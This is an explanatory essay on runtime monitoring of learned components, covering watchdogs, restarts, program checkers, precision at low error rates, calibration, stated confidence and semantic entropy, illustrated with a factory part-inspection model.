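For the inspection service, a probe would send in a stored photograph and wait for a label. If it also compared the label with the correct one, it would be a known-answer test. Any error the probe found would be real, but one photograph covers very few of the cases the service has to handle. A signal checker might raise an alarm when the queue of photographs was long, but the service might only be busy. A mimic checker would copy the latest frame and run the model on it.

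Lou and colleagues favour mimic checkers and built a tool that generates them from a program's source code. They tested it on a real failure in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs across many machines. A network problem had blocked all write requests, but the heartbeats and the administrator's status command showed the server as healthy throughout. The generated watchdog detected the fault in about seven seconds and identified the blocked function call.

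*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) followed with a larger test on partial failures, in which some of a program's functions break while the process stays alive. The generated watchdogs caught 20 of 22 real failures, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, while the best handwritten detector caught 11. However, the paper describes the watchdogs as "in general ineffective on silent correctness errors", which made up 15 of the 100 partial failures the team had studied beforehand.

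A mimic checker works because it runs under the same conditions as the main program. If the disk is failing, the checker's own attempt to write to it will fail too. But the checker would miss a wrong label, because it would run the same model on the same blurred photograph, get the same answer, "good", and finish without an error.

### Why unit tests don't fill the gap

Lou and colleagues designed their 2019 watchdog not to detect most wrong results. They argue that a watchdog should concentrate on faults that appear only in production, and that programmers should use unit tests to remove errors that follow deterministically from a program's logic. For a data store that has to keep its keys in ascending order, they write that relying on a watchdog to check the order "may be an excuse for laziness in quality assurance". They accept that tests miss some corner cases, and would add a correctness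 check if resources were no concern.

That division of labour suits sorting because a programmer can state what counts as right for every input: no key may be smaller than the one before it. If a test finds keys out of order, the programmer corrects the code. Nobody can write such a rule for cracks in photographs, which is why the factory uses a learned model. Instead of a full specification, the factory has a set of photographs that people have labelled.

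If a test on those photographs gives an error rate of 1%, the factory may reasonably install the model anyway. The remaining errors are as deterministic as a sorting bug, but there may be no line of code to correct, and retraining may remove some errors and add others. The test set also can't cover parts from a supplier that the factory hasn't used yet.

Unit tests are a weaker defence than the 2019 paper suggests, even for conventional software. In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) sampled failures from nine widely used systems. On average, in 39% of them the system silently violated a guarantee about its behaviour. This figure isn't comparable with the 15% in the 2020 study, whose sample excluded complete crashes. Of the 109 cases they examined closely, more than two thirds violated guarantees that dated from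 the system's first stable release, and existing tests often covered those guarantees.

ZooKeeper, for example, is supposed to delete certain records when the session of the client that created them ends. A test checked this with a record named /stest and passed, but in production a rare timing bug left other records in place. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) built a tool that turns such a test into a runtime check by replacing /stest with whatever record the system is handling. The resulting checks caught 15 of 20 real silent failures.

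This works when the right answer follows from a general rule, such as "the record is gone after the session ends". In 37 of the 183 tests with explicit checks that the team examined, a programmer had typed in the expected answer as a fixed value, which is much harder to generalise. Accuracy tests of the inspection model all use fixed values, and knowing that photograph 17 shows a defective part doesn't give the tool a rule for photograph 18.

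Similar checks do work on the programs that train models. *torchtest2* (2026) describes TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from training runs known to be good and checks new runs against them. It caught 18 of 20 real silent errors. But these were errors in the training process, and a model trained without such errors can still mislabel parts.

### What a restart can and cannot repair

If another monitor detected the wrong labels, a supervisor would usually restart the service. Restarting fixes many conventional faults because it clears a deadlock, a memory leak or a corrupted value from the process. Lou and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that rebooting is often effective, especially for nondeterministic failures. In the 2020 sample, 68 of the 100 partial failures persisted until someone restarted or repaired the process, but a restart did not fix all 68. During one ZooKeeper outage,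 the symptom quickly returned after a restart.

A learned model's answer depends on its input and its weights, the numbers set by training. After a restart, the program loads the same weights from disk, so a photograph it mislabeled before gets the same wrong label. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may give a different answer, but it might have done so anyway, and its error rate doesn't improve. A restart helps if a hardware error has changed the weights in memory, because the program then loads a clean copy.

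A restart fixes none of the three faults on the inspection line. The lens is still dirty, the parts still come from the new supplier, and the updated software still shifts the labels. Each restart also stops inspection for at least 22 seconds, while about 220 parts go by.

A restart can also destroy evidence. Barr complained that once a driver restarted a Camry, the engine would run normally and there would be no log of a software error to examine.

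The Azure storage server that kept crashing for lack of space shows how restarts can hide a lasting fault from the system that orders them. According to Huang and colleagues, the storage manager treated each crash as an ordinary one while virtual machines that used the storage were getting read and write errors. A failure detector eventually reacted to the number of reboots, but it classified the server as beyond repair and never identified the lack of space.

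On the inspection line, even repeated restarts might not raise an alarm. Suppose the service sends WATCHDOG=trigger after any minute without a "defective" label. If the lens is smeared, the service runs for 60 seconds and then takes 22 seconds to restart. It therefore starts once every 82 seconds, or at most four times in any five minutes. The unit file allows five, so systemd would keep restarting the service all night.

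## What a monitor must observe to tell a wrong output from a right one

A monitor can detect a wrong label only if something it observes tends to differ when the label is wrong. Let W now mean that one particular label is wrong, R that it is right, and X whatever the monitor observes. The monitor raises an alarm when X falls in some set A of suspicious values. For the alarm to be useful, it has to be more probable after a wrong label than after a right one:

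$$P(X\in A\mid W) > P(X\in A\mid R)$$

The left side is the monitor's sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs that trigger an alarm. The right side is its false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that trigger one.

A heartbeat doesn't help a monitor distinguish wrong labels from right ones, because it is equally probable after either. If the component labels photographs, blur is more useful. Suppose 40% of wrong labels come from blurred photographs, but only 2% of right labels do. The likelihood ratio is 20, so if 1% of all labels are wrong, about 17% of the labels on blurred photographs are wrong. A monitor that flagged every blurred photograph would still miss the other 60% of wrong labels.

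### The oracle problem

To measure those percentages, someone has to know which labels are wrong. In software testing, an oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is right, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it or if using one is too difficult in practice. For instance, if a program computes a number that nobody knows, there is no known right answer to compare with the result.

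The factory does have an oracle, since an inspector can examine a part under a microscope or saw it in half. Before installing the model, the factory can do this for a few thousand parts. A monitor on the running line has a tenth of a second per part and can't saw up the ones it passes. It needs a faster observation that leaves the part intact and usually matches the inspector's verdict.

### Why a perfect monitor would be a perfect classifier

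When there are only two possible labels, anyone who knows that a label is wrong also knows the right one. If a monitor flagged every wrong label and no right ones, the factory could reverse each flagged label, and every label would then be correct. Building a perfect monitor from the photographs alone is therefore at least as hard as building a perfect model.

The same reasoning limits imperfect monitors. If the model's error rate is e, and the monitor has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, reversing every flagged label gives a new error rate:

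$$e' = e(1-s)+(1-e)f$$

With e at 1%, s at 90% and f at 5%, the error rate rises to about 5%, because the monitor flags far more right labels than wrong ones. Reversal helps only if more than half the alarms are correct, which here requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.9%. If a monitor achieved that using the same photographs, the factory could combine it with the model into a better model, which would also need a monitor.

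A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having, because the gate can send flagged parts to a person. But anyone who expects a monitor to be much more accurate than the model should be able to explain where the advantage comes from. There are four main possibilities:

- The monitor performs a check that is easier than the task.
- It has information that the component lacks.
- It waits for information that arrives later.
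- It answers a weaker question, such as whether an output is safe rather than whether it is right.

### Checks that are easier than the task

Sorting is the standard example of a task whose results are easier to check than to produce. A checker has to test that the output numbers are in order and that they are the same numbers as in the input. Without the second test, a program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input would pass.

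Manuel Blum proposed program checkers in 1988, and Blum and Kannan (1995) developed the idea in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. As defined in UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a checker must accept a program that is correct on every input, and must report a bug with very high probability if the program gives a wrong answer on the input at hand. Blum also wanted the checker to be substantially faster than the program. A checker that is faster than any correct program for the task can't redo the task, so it is less likely to repeat the same bug.

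A checker can quickly test whether a sorting program's output is in order by comparing each number with the next. According to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* (Namjoshi and Zuck, 2025), testing whether the output contains the same numbers as the input is essentially as hard as sorting, unless the program supplies a certificate, an extra output that makes its result easy to check. For sorting, the certificate lists each output number's position in the input. If the input is 30, 10, 20 and the output is 10, 20, 30, the certificate is 2, 3, 1. The checker confirms that the numbers at those positions match the output and that each position is listed exactly once. This takes time proportional to the length of the list.

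UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a method that needs no certificate. The checker treats the input numbers a₁ to a_N and the output numbers b₁ to b_N as the roots of two polynomials:

$$P(x)=(x-a_1)\cdots(x-a_N),\qquad Q(x)=(x-b_1)\cdots(x-b_N)$$

The monitor then evaluates both polynomials at a random point. If the two lists contain the same numbers, the results are always equal. Suppose a faulty program returns 10, 20, 20 for the input 30, 10, 20. At x = 50, the input's polynomial P is 24,000 and the output's polynomial Q is 36,000, which exposes the error. The monitor would miss it only at x = 10 or x = 20, where P and Q are equal. In general, the polynomials for two different lists of N numbers can agree at no more than N − 1 points. For lists of a million numbers and a point drawn at random from a trillion possibilities, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

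Producing certificates can also take much less work than proving a program correct. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a 1,000-line step in a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. A proof that the step was always correct took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year. Making such a step produce a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The certificates cover only the runs that happen, which is enough for a monitor because it has no other runs to judge.

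*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) proposes AI systems that produce such certificates with their results. This approach suits tasks with an exact definition of success. For example, a language model might struggle to find a mathematical proof, but if it writes one in a formal language, a small program can check every step.

Inspection is much less suitable. A model that labels a part "defective" could mark where it found a crack so that a person could look there, but a model that labels a part "good" has no place to mark, and a wrong "good" label lets a cracked part through. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a similar asymmetry in the problem of finding a path through a network that visits every point exactly once. The path certifies the answer "yes", but the obvious certificate for "no" is a list of all the paths that fail, which may be enormous. Namjoshi and Zuck leave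 open how to certify a learned model when the specification of its task is imprecise.

### More information, later information and weaker questions

An X-ray might show a crack below the surface that no photograph could. A monitor that uses X-rays can therefore be more accurate than the model even if it is no better at reading photographs. If each scan takes 10 seconds, the machine can examine only 1 part in 100, so the factory would have to scan either a random sample or the parts that a faster monitor had flagged. The extra source also has to be right in at least some of the cases where the model is wrong, which is especially hard to ensure when the monitor is another learned model.

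Later information can be better still, since the part may break, but it arrives too late for the gate. If the factory pressure-tests its parts an hour after inspection, 36,000 parts pass before the first result. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, note that the right answers are often unavailable while a system runs. Engineers therefore often track changes in the inputs or predictions instead, as the factory does if it counts "defective" labels.

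A monitor that can't tell whether an output is right may still be able to check whether it meets a weaker requirement. For example, a monitor in a self-driving car can check that the car is able to stop before it reaches an obstacle without knowing the best speed. The weaker requirement has to cover what the operator cares about, though. A monitor that checked only whether an inspection gate let defective parts through would find nothing wrong with a gate that rejected every part.

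How well a monitor seems to work also depends on what it is scored on. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) distinguishes studies that score a monitor on the model's errors from those that score it on threats, meaning changes in the input that can make the model perform worse. Suppose the model labels 900 of 1,000 blurred photographs correctly. A monitor that flags all 1,000 and no others detects the threat perfectly, but as an error detector it raises 900 false alarms and misses every error on a sharp photograph. Scoring monitors on threats makes the strong assumption that a threat is a good measure of the hazard.

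### Where a monitor can look

A monitor can observe the component's input, its internal state, its output, a second source of information about the same case, or the later state of the world. The three faults on the inspection line affect these places differently:

| Place | Example | Smeared lens | New supplier | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sharpness and colour of the photographs | Blur | Perhaps an unfamiliar surface | No change |
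| Internal state | Numbers the model computes from a photograph | Probably unusual | Perhaps unusual | No change |
| Output | Labels, scores and hourly counts | No "defective" labels | Fewer "defective" labels | No change |
| Second source | X-ray of a sample | Missed defects | Missed defects | Labels that don't match the parts |
| Later state of the world | Pressure tests and returned parts | Defective parts among those passed | The same | The same |

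Earlier places in the table give faster but less direct evidence. For example, how unusual a photograph looks doesn't establish whether its label is right. The X-ray and the pressure test reveal the condition of the part, so they can expose all three faults. To detect shifted labels, however, the factory has to compare the X-ray with the label the gate used for that part, because comparing it with the model's label for the photograph would show no error.

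Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, divide the places to monitor into layers: data preparation, the model, the agent built around it if there is one, the servers, and the application that uses the results. They reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature, and found that monitoring concentrates on the model layer. No source covered the whole system. A factory that monitored mainly the model could easily miss the shifted labels, because that fault is in the code that delivers the model's output.

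A language-model agent can act through software tools, so its output includes those actions as well as its final answer. The 2026 review points out that a correct answer can hide a loop, an unnecessary tool call or an unsafe action along the way. It also found little evidence about which monitors work. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 tested theirs offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine in live production.

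### Measuring a monitor

Many monitors give each output a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor gives a random wrong output a higher suspicion score than a random right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong output has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

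Some monitors also have to locate an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests how well eight monitors identify the first false step in written chains of reasoning. Its main measure is the share of 107 faulty chains in which the monitor raised an alarm and identified the right step. Sensitivity alone would also count an alarm as a success if it pointed to a sound step.

Rate monitoring needs another measure, detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. Waiting longer usually reduces false alarms. If the factory looks for a "defective" label in each two-minute period instead of each minute, false alarms on a healthy line fall from three or four a day to about one every eight months, but about 6 more defective parts get through for each extra minute of delay.

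*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines success more strictly. An ideal "diagnoser" must raise an alarm within a fixed number of steps after any fault, and never raise one in a run without a fault. A monitor that only counts labels can't meet this standard, because a healthy line could by chance produce any number of good parts in a row. The factory has to accept some risk of false alarms, missed faults, or both.

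### When errors are rare

A monitor can have good sensitivity and a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the inspection model gets 1 label in 1,000 wrong, or 36 an hour. A monitor with 90% sensitivity flags about 32 of these. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 1,800 of the 35,964 correct labels, so under 2% of its alarms are for wrong labels.

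The share of alarms that are real is known as precision. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}$$

With sensitivity fixed at 90%, precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,798 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 360 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 90% |

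The usual summary scores, balanced accuracy and AUROC, don't reveal this problem because neither depends on how rare errors are. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of right outputs that raise no alarm, is 92.5% for the monitor in the first row. The monitor's AUROC would be about 0.98 if the suspicion scores of right and wrong labels followed two bell curves of equal width.

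Whether the monitor is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. Stopping the line each time would be impractical, because alarms come about every two seconds. But an inspection team that could examine 1,830 parts an hour would find about 32 wrong labels among the flagged parts, compared with about 2 in a random sample of the same size.

Counting alarms is a poor way to notice a rise in the error rate. If the error rate doubled to 2 in 1,000, there would be about 31 more alarms per hour, but the hourly count typically varies by about 42 by chance. Over a full day the rise would probably stand out, but only if the false-alarm rate stayed constant. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.1% would add about as many alarms as the doubling.

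### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any algorithm can determine if a language model hallucinates, meaning that it produces false statements. They find that this is usually impossible if the detector learns only from correct examples. The proof is about a game between a detector and an adversary:

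1. The detector has a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite. Each world is a set of true statements.
2. The adversary secretly chooses one of them as the real world, and also chooses the set of statements that the model can produce.
3. The adversary reveals the true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually.
4. After each one, the detector can ask whether the model would produce particular statements. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates.

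The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. It has unlimited computing power and doesn't have to identify that point.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when an algorithm could identify the real world from the same examples. An algorithm that has identified the real world can test more and more of the model's statements against that world until it finds a false one. To prove the converse, they run the detector on each candidate world as if that world were the model's output. They discard candidates that lack a revealed statement, and the detector eventually rules out those that contain a false one. But Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible for only a very limited range of lists of candidate worlds.

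The detector can fail even in a simple case, based on an argument that goes back to E. Mark Gold in 1967. Suppose a model can produce every whole number from 1 upwards as a part code, and either all these codes are valid or only those up to some limit are. The adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector guesses that the model makes no errors, which it must eventually do because there may be no limit. If that happens at 500, the adversary repeats the codes up to 500 until the detector changes its guess, which it must do because the limit may be 500. The adversary then continues from 501. It can repeat this process forever, so the detector never settles on an answer.

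If the adversary must also reveal false statements, labelled as false, a detector can win for any list of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector checks whether the model would produce each false statement, and guesses that the model makes no errors until it finds one the model would produce. If the limit is 500, the adversary must eventually reveal that 501 is invalid, and the detector is right from then on.

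The paper's worked example contains a mistake, although the theorem doesn't depend on it. The paper states that no detector can succeed when the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, but a detector can succeed by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far. If the real world is the even numbers, the divisor stays at 2 once the adversary has revealed the number 2, and the detector can then test the model's output against the even numbers.

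Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection is probably even harder in practice than in their game, which gives the detector perfect data and unlimited time. Their argument is reasonable for a detector that has to be right in every possible world. But the theorem doesn't rule out a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, which can be useful even though it is wrong about some outputs. The theorem also doesn't apply to monitors that learn from labelled errors. The factory gets labelled errors automatically, because an inspector who finds a crack has shown both that "defective" is right and that "good" is wrong.

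The positive result is equally limited. It puts no bound on how many labelled errors the detector needs, and it assumes that all the labels are correct. The detector also classifies the model as a whole, and a single false statement is enough for the model to count as hallucinating. Almost any real language model would fail that test, so its operator would learn little from the result. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen threshold, which would be closer to monitoring the error rate.

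## The component's own confidence

The inspection service already sends a score with every label, so the easiest per-output monitor to add is a threshold on that score. If the factory sets the threshold at 0.95, the gate accepts a label with a score of 0.98 and sends a part with a score of 0.80 to a person. This helps only if wrong labels tend to have lower scores than right ones.

### How a classifier computes its score

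The last layer of a classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For one photograph, the logits might be 2.9 for "good" and −1.0 for "defective". Since e to the power 2.9 is about 18.17 and e to the power −1.0 is about 0.37, the score for "good" is 18.17/(18.17 + 0.37), or about 0.98. Only the gap between the logits matters, so 12.9 and 9.0 would give the same score. The two scores always add up to 1, with no option for "neither", so even a photograph of a glove on the belt gets one of the two labels and a score.

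Training raises the score of the right label on the training photographs. It doesn't guarantee that the scores are calibrated on photographs from the line, so someone has to measure their calibration there.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer takes n outputs that people have checked, sorts them into bins by score, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right:

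$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_b-\text{share right}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose 800 of 1,000 labels have an average score of 0.98 and 97% of them are right, while the other 200 have an average score of 0.75 and 65% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.028.

The result changes with the number of bins, which is partly why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. This score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a stated probability of 0.98, a right answer adds 0.0004 to the sum and a wrong one adds about 0.96.

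*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors. It favoured temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, T. With T = 2, the score of 0.98 above becomes 0.88. Engineers choose T using data held back from training. Accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because the largest logit is still the largest. With only two labels, the order of the scores doesn't change either, so the same parts rank as most doubtful and the AUROC is the same. Temperature scaling can make a score of 0.95 mean a 95% chance of being right, but it doesn't help the inspection monitor separate wrong labels from right ones.

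### A calibrated score that catches nothing

Suppose the smeared lens makes all the photographs look alike, and the model labels every part "good" with a score of 0.99. As before, the service misses all 360 defects an hour, but 99% of its labels are right, which matches the score, so the ECE is zero.

No threshold helps, because all the confidence scores are the same. At 0.95 the monitor accepts every part, and at 0.995 it sends every part to a person. The AUROC is therefore 0.5. The Brier score still looks excellent, at 0.0099, because so few parts are defective.

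The 0.99 is the share of good parts on the line, which the factory knew before it installed a camera. To expose the problem, an inspector would have to examine the defective parts separately and find that the model gave "good" a score of 0.99 on every one. That requires an oracle to identify the defective parts, because checking calibration across all parts would not reveal the problem.

### High scores far from the training data

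A real model might also give high scores for photographs unlike any in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a strong version of this for networks built from ReLUs, very common units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. The argument runs as follows:

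1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take almost any input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. Beyond some point, the scaled input stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α.
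4. Softmax turns a growing gap into a score that approaches 1.

If the gap is 0.5α, the score is 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The theorem requires that no two labels have logits with exactly the same slope in a region, a condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because with T = 2 an input twice as far out gets the same score.

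Multiplying a photograph's pixel values by α makes it brighter, but only until the pixels reach their maximum value. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. It does show that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall as inputs become less like the training data, but the size of the problem on a given camera has to be measured. They also show that networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only near stored examples, avoid the flaw by giving almost equal scores to all labels far from the data. For ReLU networks, they propose extra training on noise images, with a penalty for high scores near them. This sharply lowered confidence on noise and on some unrelated images, with similar accuracy on the original task. Other methods compute a separate score for how unfamiliar an input is.

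### Token probabilities in language models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses softmax to give each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9 has a probability of about 0.62. Longer answers nearly always have lower probabilities, so engineers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

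The probability a model assigns to its answer reflects doubt about the wording as well as doubt about the facts. If a model is equally likely to answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris", the probability is split among the three versions, although all of them are right.

A model's confidence may mean something different when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the open model Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights, and fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six signals. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the coefficient for the probability of the answer's tokens was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. Althoubi concludes that a confident answer token predicts an error when reasoning is on, perhaps because the model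 has settled on an answer well before it writes that token. The negative coefficient doesn't establish this, because a signal fitted alongside five related ones can have a negative coefficient even if, taken alone, its higher values go with correct answers. The reversal also didn't appear in the 32-billion-parameter version. An operator who switches on a reasoning mode should still test the confidence threshold again.

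### Stated confidence

An operator who can't see token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of which concerned facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

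The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matches Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places. The Brier score also depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it can't separate the two cleanly.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models as financial analysts. Each had to answer 41 questions three times from a folder of documents, once with only the relevant files and once with many irrelevant ones added. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant files, it stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. From the counts that Sánchez gives, a threshold of 90 would have had these results:

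| Model and folder | Answers sent to a person | Errors among them | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant files only | 0 of 123 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, irrelevant files added | 5 of 123 | 4 | 22 |
| Fable 5, relevant files only | 26 of 123 | 8 | 5 |
| Fable 5, irrelevant files added | 37 of 118 | 14 | 9 |

With only the relevant files, a confidence threshold that sent about a fifth of Fable 5's answers to a person for checking would have caught 8 of its 13 errors. The same threshold would have caught none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 errors, much like the threshold on the smeared lens.

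Some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct. Sánchez's grader compared text, and an audit found that it rejected correct answers in unexpected forms, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers in the folder with irrelevant files had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. The test is also small, and its only author works for a company. Still, regrading seems unlikely to make a threshold useful if it sends no answers to a person.

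Stated confidence can be somewhat informative even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, and estimate its chance of resolving each. An audit removed 13. On the remaining 87, the estimates predicted which conjectures it would resolve with an AUROC of 0.714, which is well above chance (0.5) but far from reliable. The range of estimates was narrow by design, which makes ranking harder.

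Researchers still disagree about what a model's stated confidence measures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that it tracks how firmly the model is committed to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right.

### Semantic entropy

In repeated sampling, an operator asks a language model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, instead of asking it for a confidence number. The answers can differ because a language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random. The method doesn't work on the inspection model, which gives a photograph the same label every time.

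Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version, which measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
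3. Compute the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how widely the answers spread across different meanings.

If P(c) is the probability of cluster c, the semantic entropy is:

$$SE=-\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

The main version of the method calculates P(c) by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the cluster. A simpler version, for when the model's probabilities aren't available, uses the share of all answers that fall in the cluster and performs about as well.

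Suppose a technician asks a factory's language model how hot a furnace should be for a new alloy, and the ten answers fall into three clusters:

| Meaning | Sample wordings | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 °C | "540 °C", "Heat it to 540 degrees Celsius" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 520 °C | "The furnace should be at 520 °C" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 500 °C | "About 500 °C" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

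The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. A measure based on exact wording would give 2.30 whenever no two answers had the same wording, even if they all meant 540 °C.

The clustering can go wrong. In one example from the paper, the correct launch date of a television service was 1 October 1998. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, and the method counted this as disagreement.

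Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on token sequences and 0.698 for P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true". The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old.

Semantic entropy's results on newer models depend heavily on the questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.884 on general trivia but 0.688 on medical questions when used on the small model Llama 3.2 3B. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 0.844 and 0.648. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, compared with 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features.

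Althoubi got better results with the entropy of eight sampled answers, which had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 over eight configurations of open models and five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The answers were numbers or option letters, so clustering them by meaning, usually the hardest step, was easy.

Lucky guesses also limit how high these figures can go. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right. If it either knows an answer or guesses evenly, it knew 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were luck. Nothing in its output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the best possible AUROC is 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.735. The measured figure of 0.605 is poor, but less so against a maximum of 0.735 than against 1.

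### Errors that the model repeats

The main objection to repeated sampling is that it detects only wrong answers that vary. If all ten answers are 540 °C, the semantic entropy is 0 even if the right temperature is 480 °C. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and separated errors that appeared in all 15 with the same meaning from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 for the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

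That collapse follows largely from the definition, since Tan and colleagues picked out errors on which the samples agree and then scored a method that looks for disagreement. More worryingly, as models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling therefore can't detect a growing share of the errors that remain.

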